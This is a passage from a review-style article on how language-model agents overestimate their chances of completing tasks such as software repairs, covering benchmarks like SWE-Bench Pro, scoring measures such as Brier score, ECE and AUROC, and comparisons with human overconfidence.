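# Overconfidence of language-model agents in forecasting their own task success

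## What an agent is asked to forecast, and how the forecast is scored

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command-line shell, a text editor or a web browser. Before handing a task to an agent, someone who wants to know how likely it is to finish can ask it for a probability, called a success forecast. Researchers collect forecasts on many tasks, let the agents attempt the tasks, and compare the forecasts with the results. In the experiments published since late 2025, the forecasts are usually too high, and they only weakly separate the tasks that agents finish from the tasks that they fail. An agent can have either of these faults without the other.

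*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software engineer who is considering using a coding agent to fix an error in an authentication service. She first asks for the chance of success. A model with access to the bug report and the repository (the project's source files and their history) estimates 72%, citing a clear issue, an error message that points to the problem, and a repair that follows patterns already in the code. The agent then writes a patch (a set of changes to the files), but it fails.

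Researchers take their tasks from benchmarks, which are published collections of tasks with a fixed method of grading that determines what counts as failure. Kaddour and colleagues used SWE-Bench Pro, which contains 1,865 problems from 41 actively maintained repositories (Deng and Da, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). Some of the problems could take a professional software engineer hours or days, and human reviewers checked that each one comes with enough information to be solvable. In such benchmarks, a program called the evaluation harness grades each attempt automatically. It checks out the repository, supplies the task, applies the agent's change and runs the tests that decide between pass and fail (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026). SWE-Bench Pro builds on an older benchmark, SWE-bench, in which a repair must pass both the project's existing tests and new tests that verify the repair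 (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The new tests are called hidden tests because the agent has no access to them while it works. The success rate is the share of attempts that pass.

In practice, an agent forecasting its own success is predicting whether its work will pass tests it cannot read. The forecast can be wrong because the agent misjudged its own code or because it misjudged what the tests would require, and the score does not distinguish between these errors. The wording of the question tends not to make clear that the forecast is about tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, the other main experimental source on the subject, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ask a coding agent that has just submitted its work how likely it is that its edits "have resolved the issue". They then score the answer against the test results.

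### One attempt and the average attempt

An agent can attempt the same task twice and get different results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how often this happens in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran twelve combinations of model, tool software and settings ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of SWE-bench, which produced 60,000 trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' output. Pairs of trajectories often diverged within the first few percent of the text and led to quite different solutions. Results varied even at temperature 0, a setting that should in theory remove the randomness from a model's output. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every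 time, so it both succeeded and failed on about 37% of the tasks.

Scores can also vary between runs on tasks other than coding. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business web applications, includes an expense-reimbursement task on which one model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another.

A forecast could be about whether this particular attempt will succeed or about how often the model succeeds over many attempts. Before work begins, both forecasts should be the same, because nothing yet sets this attempt apart from any other. If a model solves a task in half of its attempts, the right forecast is 50%, and more self-knowledge would not improve it. Once the agent is at work, the two forecasts can differ. For the current attempt, an agent that has already found the bug should forecast a higher chance of success than its usual rate, and an agent that has broken the program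 and cannot see why should forecast a lower one.

Researchers who run each task only once can compare a forecast only with a single, noisy outcome. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) instead has each model attempt every task 32 times independently, and compares the model's forecast with the share of attempts that succeeded. On one command-line task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of success. Qwen3.5-9B, the smaller model, succeeded in none of its 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 (81%). If GLM-5.2 had made only one attempt, it would have had about a one-in-five chance of failing, which would have made a fairly accurate forecast look bad.

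Much earlier work on confidence in language models concerns whether one answer or action is correct. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, argues that an agent should instead forecast whether the whole attempt will succeed, since a long task usually has many routes to a solution and it is often unclear what a "correct" step would be. The target is P(Y = 1 | h), where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, and h is the history of the attempt so far.

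Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step does not generally give its chance of completing the whole task. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show this with a two-step task in which both steps succeed only if the same fair coin lands heads. A 50% forecast for each step is correct, and the product is 25%, but the task has a 50% chance of success because the steps succeed or fail together. If step one instead succeeds only on heads and step two only on tails, the step forecasts are still correct and their product is still 25%, but the task can never succeed. Real agents also go back and repair their mistakes, which complicates the calculation further.

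### From knowing an answer to finishing a task

Asking a model to predict its own success predates agents. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, distinguishes two probabilities for models that answer questions. P(True) is the probability that a specific proposed answer is correct. P(IK), for "probability that I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly when no answer has yet been proposed.

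To train a model to produce P(IK), they sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". They then trained an extra output on the model to predict the label. By their definition, the true P(IK) is therefore the share of sampled answers that are correct, which is an average over attempts, like the one Suvarna and colleagues take over 32 attempts. Having the model state its confidence in words brought no major gains in early experiments, and they kept the extra output. Agent experiments mostly rely on the stated number, and whether that number reflects anything that guides the agent has to be tested separately.

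Even on plain questions, a model can have a high success rate without the relevant knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues give an example they credit to Owain Evans. A model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about 75% of the time if it picks integers at random. It would earn a P(IK) of 0.75 without knowing what a composite number is.

P(IK) might reflect only how hard a question is for any model, rather than what a particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models, A and B, of the same size and design but trained on different data. They compared the models on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. On the questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On those that only B answered correctly, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. Each model's P(IK) did reflect something specific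 to that model, but the differences are only five to seven percentage points. The same doubt applies to every agent that forecasts its own success, since a sensible guess about a bug's difficulty can be mistaken for self-knowledge.

Kaddour and colleagues carried the idea over to agents under the name P(IS), "probability that I succeed". Their definition is

P(IS) = P(agent_M succeeds on t | I)

where t is the task, M is the underlying language model, and I is the information available when someone asks: a task description, the state of the repository, part of a trajectory, or a finished patch. Whether a model can name the capital of France depends on what it retained from training. Whether it can repair a bug depends as well on a run of edits, commands and tests that has yet to happen, and on what the tools return along the way.

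The forecaster can be the agent doing the task or a separate copy of the same model. Kaddour and colleagues use a separate copy, with its own instructions, to estimate whether the agent will succeed. Barkan and colleagues ask the working agent itself. The working agent has its whole trajectory in context, whereas a separate copy has only the material the researchers give it.

### Before, during and after the attempt

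The information I changes as the agent works, so researchers classify forecasts by when the agent makes them. It makes an in-advance estimate before the attempt, and studies differ in what information they give it at that point. Suvarna and colleagues supply only the task description. Kaddour and colleagues also let the forecaster read and search the repository, but not change files or run code. They reason that an agent free to try things might anchor on its own half-finished solution, and its forecast would no longer be a judgment about the task in the abstract.

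In-progress estimates come while the agent is working, when the forecaster has the trajectory so far, including false starts and error messages. Barkan and colleagues ask for an estimate after every tool call, and Kaddour and colleagues ask at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. After-the-fact estimates come when the work is complete but the harness has not yet graded it. In Barkan and colleagues' setup, this is when the forecaster has the most information. Kaddour and colleagues use a reviewer that is given the task, the patch and the altered repository but not the trajectory, so it may lack clues that were available halfway through.

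For the authentication error, the estimated chance of success rose from 72% before the agent started to 78% while it worked and 92% once the patch was finished. Another reviewer, told to look for bugs, still estimated 85%.

The stages differ in the kind of judgment they require as well as in the evidence. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), a study of embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space, separates judging current progress from forecasting the final outcome. To judge progress, an agent needs only to check which requirements are met now. A forecast of the outcome also depends on future actions whose effects are uncertain. An agent can therefore be right that it has repaired one function but wrong that it will finish the task. People also call a judgment made after the last action a forecast, but it is closer to an inspection because no actions remain to be predicted.

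### Three things that overconfidence can mean

Psychologists used the word "overconfidence" to mean several different things long before anyone applied it to agents. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence in the research on people. Overestimation is thinking one did better than one really did, as when a student believes she got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is an exaggerated view of one's rank, as when a student guesses that her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is too much certainty that one's belief is accurate. When researchers ask people for ranges that should contain the right answer 90% of the time, the ranges contain it less than half of the time.

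The agent experiments measure overestimation of an agent's own success. An agent that gives itself a 72% chance of success makes no claim about how it compares with other agents. Moore and Healy found that on difficult tasks people overestimate their scores while believing that they did worse than others, and that this pattern reverses on easy tasks. If agents behave at all like people here, a hard set of tasks will produce more overestimation than an easy set, so a measure of a model's overconfidence will depend on the tasks as well as the model.

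Overprecision is harder to exclude from the measurement. Moore and Healy point out that when people give a probability of success for one item at a time, overestimation and overprecision are the same thing, because someone who is too sure of getting an item right is both overrating their performance and being too certain. They suggest asking people about their score over a whole set of items, which reduces the problem. Agent researchers nearly always ask item by item and then average the forecasts. The average reveals general optimism, but it can miss forecasts that are too extreme in both directions. For example, an agent might forecast 95% for half of its tasks and 5% for the rest when the true rates are 70% and 30%. Its average forecast and its success rate would both be 50%, even though every forecast was off by 25 percentage points.

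### Five forecasts, scored

This section uses a small invented example to define the measures. An agent gives forecasts for five tasks, attempts each once, and solves two of them, A and D.

| Task | Forecast | Result | Squared error | Forecast less 36 points | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | solved | 0.010 | 54% | 0.212 |
| B | 80% | failed | 0.640 | 44% | 0.194 |
| C | 80% | failed | 0.640 | 44% | 0.194 |
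| D | 70% | solved | 0.090 | 34% | 0.436 |
| E | 60% | failed | 0.360 | 24% | 0.058 |
| Average | 76% | 40% solved | 0.348 | 40% | 0.218 |

The average forecast is 76% and the success rate is 40%. Overconfidence is the average forecast minus the success rate, which here is 36 percentage points. A negative difference would be underconfidence. Kaddour et al. and Barkan et al. both use "overconfidence" in this sense.

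Calibration is a stricter requirement because it applies at every level of forecast. About 70% of the tasks given a 70% forecast should succeed, and the same goes for 20% or 95%. Lin and colleagues write this as Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every value p that the forecast c can take. The agent in the example gave 80% to two tasks and solved neither, but two tasks are far too few to establish a frequency. Researchers therefore pool forecasts of similar size into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between the mean forecast and the success rate in each bin, weighted by the number of forecasts in the bin.

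ECE depends on how the forecasts are binned. With ten bins of equal width, the forecasts of 90, 80, 70 and 60% fall into separate bins with gaps of 10, 80, 30 and 60 points. The 80% bin counts double because it holds two tasks, and the ECE is 0.52. A single bin for all the forecasts gives 0.36. The narrow bins inflate the error because most of the occupied ones contain a single task, so their success rates can only be 0 or 100%. More data reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Hathidara uses ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of forecasts into each of ten bins. Lin and colleagues warn that such choices can change which method scores best, so ECE figures from different papers cannot be safely compared.

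The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, and lower is better. Task A contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and task B contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64; over all five tasks the average is 0.348. An agent that forecast 50% for every task would do better, with a score of 0.25.

The error is squared so that an agent gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is p and the agent states c, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The forecast doesn't affect the first term, and the second is smallest when c equals p, so overstating or understating the chance makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. With a true chance of 40%, a forecast of 40% has an expected squared error of 0.24, and a forecast of 76% has one of about 0.37.

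A Brier score combines three terms, according to a 1973 decomposition by Murphy that Lin and colleagues cite. The reliability term is zero under perfect calibration, the resolution term rewards telling easy cases from hard ones, and the third term depends only on the success rate. A model can improve its score through either of the first two.

Discrimination is how well the forecasts rank successes above failures, whatever their general level. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) writes it as P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½P(p⁺ = p⁻), where p⁺ is the forecast for a success and p⁻ the forecast for a failure, so a tie counts as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The example has two successes and three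 failures, which makes six pairs. Task A's forecast of 90% is higher than those for all three failures, while Task D's 70% is higher only than the forecast for E. Four of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.67.

Studies can pair an agent's forecasts with outcomes in different ways. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses one forecast and one outcome for each complete trajectory, as in the example. Hathidara collects a forecast at every step, and notes that pooling them all can produce a good AUROC for several different reasons: the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the attempt is nearly over. Between-task AUROC averages the forecasts on each task and compares tasks, so it measures whether the agent can tell which tasks are hard. Within-task AUROC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task. This holds difficulty constant, so it measures whether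 the agent can tell that a particular attempt is going wrong. The strictest version also compares only forecasts made at the same step number. Within-task AUROC requires several attempts at each task, and most studies of agents' forecasts collect only one.

Subtracting 36 points from every forecast in the example lowers the average to 40%, equal to the success rate, so overconfidence falls to zero. The Brier score improves from 0.348 to 0.218, a drop of 0.36 squared. But the order of the five tasks has not changed, so the AUROC is still four out of six. Task D, which the agent solved, still ranks below B and C, which it failed, and anyone using this order to choose which tasks to hand over would make the same choices as before. The correction required only the overall success rate and no information about any individual task.

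An agent could go further and forecast 40%, its success rate, for every task. Its overconfidence and ECE would both be zero. Lin and colleagues make the general point that a constant forecast at the success rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the cases that will turn out well from those that won't. Every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score is 0.24, which is better than the score of the agent's original forecasts, so anyone who looked only at that measure would prefer the constant even though the original forecasts had some of the ranking right.

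In the opposite case, the agent gives 99% and 98% to the tasks that it solves and 97%, 96% and 95% to the ones that it fails. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but it is overconfident by 57 points and has a Brier score of 0.55. A user who took the forecasts at face value would accept all five pieces of work, while a user who had learned from past results to accept only forecasts of 98% or more would accept just the two solved tasks.

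An agent whose average forecast matches its success rate may therefore still be unable to tell which tasks it will fail, and an agent that ranks its tasks well may not succeed on 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance. Calibration and ranking need separate tests, and ranking is harder to measure with few tasks. A hundred tasks are enough to show a gap of tens of points between forecast and success rate. Ranking is measured by comparing successes with failures, so its precision depends on having enough of both. Kaddour and colleagues had a hundred tasks per model, with between 22 and 35 successes, and their 95% confidence intervals for AUROC were about 0.25 wide, which is half the distance between chance (0.5) and a perfect score (1).

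## Estimates made before starting a task

Models overestimate their chances of success before they start work. The simplest evidence comes from an experiment without agents, the first of three by Barkan and colleagues. The researchers asked language models whether they could write a single Python function in one attempt, without tools. The tasks came from BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 problems. Each problem includes the function's name and inputs, a description of what it must do and an example of its use.

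Barkan and colleagues gave the model the problem but told it not to solve it yet. They warned that it might have to solve the problem later and that failing after a prediction of success would be "a very costly mistake", so it should consider the question with great care. The model had to reply with only a percentage. In response to a separate prompt, the same model wrote the function, and tests showed whether it worked. The researchers wanted wording that would encourage careful estimates without telling the models outright to avoid overconfidence. If the warning had any effect, it should have lowered the forecasts.

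Every model tested from the Llama, GPT and Claude families overestimated its success rate, including the newest, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Within the Claude family, more capable models overestimated less, while the other two families showed no trend. The gap between a model's forecast and its success rate can shrink because its forecasts fall or because it gets better at the tasks, so the Claude trend alone doesn't show that newer models judge their own abilities more cautiously.

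Several of these models are reasoning models, which write long intermediate text, usually hidden from the user, before they answer. On a task this small, a reasoning model could write and check the whole function in that text before stating a percentage, which would make the percentage an after-the-fact estimate. Barkan and colleagues therefore ran the reasoning models with a reasoning budget of zero.

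Turning off hidden reasoning ensured that the models made their forecasts before attempting the tasks, but it also meant that the experiment tested them without their full abilities as forecasters or programmers. The instruction to consider the question carefully could do little, because the models had no hidden text to reason in and were allowed to print only a number. Perhaps a model that listed the difficulties first would be less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues call the exclusion of hidden reasoning a significant limitation. Their third experiment allows hidden reasoning, since its tasks are too long for any model to finish that way, and the reasoning models there forecast no better than the others.

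### Forecasting a repair in a real repository

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro, where a repair changes an average of 107 lines across about four files and an attempt can take 15 minutes. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. For every task, a separate copy of the same model explored the repository with read-only access and then estimated the chance of success on a scale from 0 to 100.

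Investigating a task beforehand can reveal real obstacles. In one case, an agent tried and failed to add a new dark-mode option to qutebrowser, a web browser. The forecaster had given it a 45% chance of success because the change depended on the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software qutebrowser is built on, and the agent would have no reference to look it up in.

All three models solved far fewer tasks than they forecast. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex forecast a success rate of about 70% and solved 35% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 forecast about 64% and solved 27%, and Gemini 3 Pro forecast 99% and solved 22%. With only 100 tasks, luck could move each success rate by eight or nine points in either direction, much less than the gaps of 35, 37 and 77 points.

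The study's abstract gives a different pair of figures for Gemini 3 Pro, a predicted success rate of 77% against an actual rate of 22%. That prediction came from a reviewer that could see the finished patch. Before the work began, the model's average forecast was 99%, which was too high by 77 percentage points, a gap that happens to match the reviewer's 77% forecast.

The forecasts behind these averages were too high at nearly every confidence level. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so it equals overconfidence only if no bin has forecasts that are too low. The two measures of the in-advance forecasts match to two decimal places for GPT-5.2-Codex (0.35) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.77), and they are close for Claude Opus 4.5 (ECE 0.38, overconfidence 0.37).

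The Brier scores were 0.33 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.77 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.34 for Claude Opus 4.5, all worse than the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast. Each model would have scored almost the same by giving its own average forecast to every task (0.35, 0.76 and 0.33, respectively), so varying the forecasts from task to task added about as much error as it removed.

Consulting all three models would not have helped much. Their forecasts before starting fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but Kaddour and colleagues found that only 13% of these unanimous predictions were correct.

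### Confident failures and doubted successes

Across all the methods Kaddour and colleagues studied, including reviews of finished work, 62% of the forecasts on failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of the forecasts on solved tasks were below 30%. The three models solved about 28% of tasks on average. At these rates, a batch of 100 tasks would include about 45 failures with a forecast of at least 70% and about three successes with a forecast below 30%.

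The high average estimate alone could explain both figures. Suppose a forecaster ignored the task and picked its estimates at random, with 62% of them at 70% or more and 11% below 30%. It would give high estimates to 62% of its failures and low estimates to 11% of its successes, which matches both figures.

The choice of cut-offs also affects the results, because they are equally far from 50% while the success rates were between 22% and 35%. A forecaster that gave each of Claude Opus 4.5's tasks a 27% chance of success, the model's true success rate, would be perfectly calibrated. By these cut-offs, it would still count as underconfident on every task that Claude solved and overconfident on none that Claude failed.

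Showing that agents have special difficulty foreseeing failure also requires knowing how often they gave 70% or more to the tasks they solved. If that share is also close to 62%, their high average forecast explains the whole asymmetry. Kaddour and colleagues report that when agents review finished patches, their forecasts for successes and failures overlap almost completely, which suggests that the high average explains most of the asymmetry.

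### The hard-benchmark objection

Agents may look overconfident only because the tasks are so hard. An agent that always estimates an 80% chance of success would be overconfident by 58 points on a set of tasks of which it solves 22%, but underconfident by 15 points on a set of which it solves 95%. Researchers who build benchmarks favor hard tasks, since a benchmark that every model already solves can't be used to compare them.

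How benchmark builders select tasks could make this overconfidence worse. Most bug reports that look routine may well describe bugs that an agent can fix. If a builder keeps mainly the reports on which agents fail, a forecast that would be sensible for routine-looking reports in general will be too high for the benchmark. The agent has no information about this selection unless someone provides it.

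Some agents give nearly the same forecast for every task. In a small test by Hathidara, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters forecast exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 household tasks in a text simulation. Some of these may be missing forecasts, which Hathidara's software also records as 50%. The model succeeds on about 20% of such tasks, so it is overconfident by about 30 points. The same forecast would be underconfident by 30 points on tasks it could solve 80% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts, which average 99%, are also nearly constant, and they would look excellent on tasks it nearly always solved.

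The best test is to give the same models an easier and a harder set of tasks and see whether their forecasts change. Suvarna and colleagues did this with two sets of command-line tasks. OpenThoughts-TBLite has 100 tasks within the reach of smaller models, 40 of them easy. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, only four of them easy. The researchers asked each model for five forecasts per task and averaged them.

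The table shows these results alongside those of Kaddour and colleagues on SWE-Bench Pro. The average forecasts for the command-line tasks are rounded sums of the success rate and the overconfidence that Suvarna and colleagues report.

| Model | Tasks | Average forecast | Success rate | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 86% | 73% | 13 |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 77% | 62% | 15 |
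| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 77% | 55% | 22 |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 56% | 32% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 80% | 42% | 38 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63% | 22% | 41 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | SWE-Bench Pro | 70% | 35% | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 64% | 27% | 37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-Bench Pro | 99% | 22% | 77 |

If the three terminal models had ignored difficulty, their average forecasts would have been the same on both collections. Their overconfidence would have grown by as much as their success rates fell, which was about 11 points for GLM-5.2, 24 for Tmax-9B and 20 for Qwen3.5-9B. It grew by only two or three points, because the models' forecasts fell by roughly eight or nine points for every ten-point drop in success on the harder collection. The objection is right about the direction, but it explains only a small part of the gap for these models.

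It also doesn't explain why models with similar success rates differ so much in overconfidence. Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-Bench Pro and Qwen3.5-9B on Terminal-Bench 2.1 both solved 22% of their tasks, but Gemini was overconfident by 77 points and Qwen by 41. The comparison is rough because the forecasters had different information, but Gemini's was more overconfident even though it could read the repository and Qwen's had only a description.

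Comparing models on the same tasks gives the objection more support. On TBLite, the three models' average forecasts lie between 77% and 86%, although their success rates range from 42% to 73%. Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work, solves 13 percentage points more of the TBLite tasks than Qwen3.5-9B does, but its average forecast is three points lower. The forecasts seem to vary with the difficulty of the task much more than with the ability of the model. Three models provide only weak evidence for this, and some individual tasks are counterexamples. On mlflow-register, Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and succeeded in one of its 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded in 29.

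A model forecasting from only a task description also doesn't know what software it will work with. Qwen3.5-9B solved about 43% of the TBLite tasks with the tool software that Suvarna and colleagues used in their main experiments, and 25% with another package, OpenHands. The forecasting question mentions only "a terminal environment", so the forecast would have been the same for both, and the model's overconfidence would have been about 55 points with OpenHands instead of 38. Measured overconfidence therefore depends partly on the software, and the 38-point figure describes the model used with one particular package.

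The experiments on Python functions also bear on the objection. BigCodeBench is not uniformly hard for the models that Barkan and colleagues tested. All the models in the original set solved 271 of the 1,140 tasks, and all of them failed 193, so each model's success rate must lie between 24% and 83%. For their second experiment, the researchers mixed tasks from these two groups so that each model had a 50% chance of getting one it could solve, which made the collection neither hard nor easy overall. Every model's average forecast was still above 50%.

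Agents were therefore overconfident before starting tasks at success rates from 22% to 73%. None of these experiments measured overconfidence on tasks that agents almost always finish, where a forecaster that always gives the same estimate, as the objection supposes, would be underconfident.

### Easy and hard questions

The closest evidence on easier tasks comes from models that answer questions, not from agents. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 38 kinds of task. Its Standard set comes from BIG-Bench, an older collection, and includes questions about the periodic table and checkmate-in-one chess positions. Its Hard set draws on benchmarks at the limit of what models can do, such as the mathematics and science questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

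On the Standard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly underconfident, with average confidence 2.5 points below its accuracy. On the Hard set, it was overconfident by 19.6 points. The hard-benchmark objection predicts this rise in overconfidence on harder tasks.

However, the models gave these ratings after writing their answers. In the same reply, each model rated itself on seven scales from 1 to 10, with confidence last. Bhattacharyya and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and treated them as probabilities, but a confidence rating of 8 out of 10 is not an estimate that 80% of such answers are correct. An underestimate of 2.5 points is small enough that the conversion could account for it.

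The same study contains larger underestimates for Claude, of 17 points on the Standard set and 6 on the Hard set, but these come from a question about how much effort the task took. The study reverses the effort scale, so that a report of high effort counts as a prediction of failure. The reversed ratings help separate right answers from wrong ones, but they don't necessarily reflect the model's estimated probability of success, since a model that reports high effort may still expect to have succeeded.

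In this study, all twelve models were more overconfident on the Hard set, by 12 to 40 points. Overconfidence rose from 10.8 to 37.2 points for GPT-5.2 mini and from 25.2 to 49.2 for Llama 3.3 70B. These increases are far larger than the two or three points on the terminal tasks. If two models are tested on different sets of questions, a difference in their overconfidence could easily be due to the questions.

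Yet the other eleven models were overconfident on the Standard set too, by 10 to 41 points, so a hard benchmark only increases overconfidence they already have. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also collected some ratings before the models answered, in a test that let the models decline questions. That test used only the Hard set, so it can't show how difficulty affects estimates made in advance.

### How people compare

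People tend to overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones, a pattern that Moore and Healy found and that psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) compared models' advance estimates on multiple-choice questions with results from the psychological literature. According to Barkan and colleagues, the models' calibration was less sensitive to difficulty than people's. The results on the terminal tasks fit this finding, since models were only slightly more overconfident on the harder collection.

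People underestimate their success on easy tasks, but agents have not yet been found to do so in forecasts made before starting. Agents may really differ from people in this way, or the tasks they were asked about may not have been easy enough. The highest success rate in the table is GLM-5.2's 73% on TBLite. The agent still failed more than a quarter of the time, so TBLite does not count as easy for this comparison.

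In the most direct comparison of people and models, *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked both to estimate their performance before and after answering trivia questions and questions about hand-drawn pictures. According to Barkan and colleagues' summary, models were usually about as good as people, or better, at predicting which questions they would get right. This result concerns how well they ranked the questions more than how high their estimates were on average. Still, it suggests that people also have poor foresight about their own performance, so replacing an agent's forecast with a human worker's forecast about the human's own work might not help much.

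But a trivia question takes seconds, and a person can often tell at once whether the answer is familiar, while a repair in an unfamiliar repository takes far longer and much of the difficulty appears only along the way. Barkan and colleagues have no human baseline for their long coding tasks, and they say that collecting human forecasts on them would have been far more expensive than on questions of the kind Cash and colleagues used. They also note that the average person may be the wrong standard, since there is evidence that a small minority of people are quite well calibrated.

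An ongoing study by Don Moore, of Moore and Healy, also compares people with models. According to the Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, people and models guess how others answered survey questions, then estimate their own performance and that of others. The study will measure overestimation, overplacement and overprecision separately, which the agent experiments don't do. The platform invited outsiders to submit predictions of the results until November 30, 2026.

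### Which models the measurements cover

The newest proprietary models in these experiments on agents' advance estimates are GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which Kaddour and colleagues tested for a February 2026 paper. The newest ones in the experiment on Python functions are GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The October 2026 terminal experiment is more recent, but Suvarna and colleagues chose GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, so that they could run every model under the same conditions. None of the experiments includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

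The older figures may not apply to these models. GLM-5.2 was much less overconfident than the two small models tested with it, and the Claude models became less overconfident as they became more capable, though the GPT and Llama models did not. Rising success rates also limit how overconfident a model can be. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the best systems on the public ranking that Suvarna and colleagues consulted in October 2026 solve 87.4% of the tasks. A system with that success rate would be overconfident by only 12.6 percentage points if it forecast 100% every time, and underconfident by 7.4 points if it always forecast 80%.

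## Telling the tasks it will finish from the tasks it will fail

An agent that overestimates its chances on every task can still be useful if it gives its highest forecasts to the tasks it will finish. In the experiment on single Python functions, Barkan and colleagues found that most models could do this slightly better than chance. *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, the workshop version of their paper, calls the ability "somewhat better-than-random". Newer and larger models generally ranked the tasks no better than older and smaller ones. In the Claude family, ranking ability, measured by AUROC, rose as the models became more capable, but most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

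That experiment covered 1,140 tasks, enough to detect even a weak ability to tell successes from failures in advance. A model that forecast at random would get an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.55 at least 95% of the time, so a true AUROC of 0.6 would be easy to distinguish from chance.

The experiment on repository repairs had only 100 tasks per model. For forecasts made before starting, Kaddour and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75), 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 (0.49 to 0.78) and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. They give no interval for Gemini, whose forecasts averaged 99% and so could hardly vary between tasks.

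With GPT's 35 successes in 100 tasks, random forecasts would produce an AUROC between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of experiments. GPT's score is at the upper end of that range, and Claude's is in about the same position. The results fit a weak ability to rank tasks and, less well, no ability at all. They don't fit a strong ability, because the intervals for both scores end below 0.8. They also can't show whether Claude ranks tasks better than GPT, because the 0.02 gap between their scores is much smaller than either interval. Halving the width of the intervals would take about 400 tasks instead of 100.

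Kaddour and colleagues also measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which emphasizes the top of the ranking. It is roughly the success rate among the highest-ranked tasks, averaged over increasingly long lists. A random order scores about the overall success rate. GPT's advance forecasts scored 0.52, compared with 0.35 for a random order. Gemini's forecasts scored between 0.21 and 0.27 across all methods, compared with 0.22 for a random order.

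### Choosing the better half of a task list

Suppose a user has 100 tasks, of which the agent would finish 35, and can hand over only 50. A random choice would include about 17 or 18 of the 35. If the user instead picks the 50 tasks with the highest forecasts, those might include 23 that the agent would finish and 27 that it would fail, leaving 12 successes and 38 failures in the other half.

If the forecasts take only two values, one for each half, this is an AUROC of 0.62. There are 35 × 65 = 2,275 ways to pair a success with a failure. The success has the higher forecast in 23 × 38 = 874 pairs, and the failure has the higher forecast in 12 × 27 = 324. The remaining 1,077 pairs are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is (874 + 538.5) / 2,275 = 0.62.

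The user gets 23 finished tasks instead of 17 or 18. More than half of the chosen tasks still fail, and the user has skipped 12 that the agent would have finished. If the forecasts vary more gradually, following one bell curve for the successes and another for the failures, the higher-ranked half contains only about 21 successes. A perfect ranking would put all 35 successes in that half.

The user would also overestimate the success rate of the chosen half. GPT's forecasts averaged about 70% over all its tasks, so they would average at least that much over the chosen half, but only 46% of those tasks succeed in this example.

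### When three models agree

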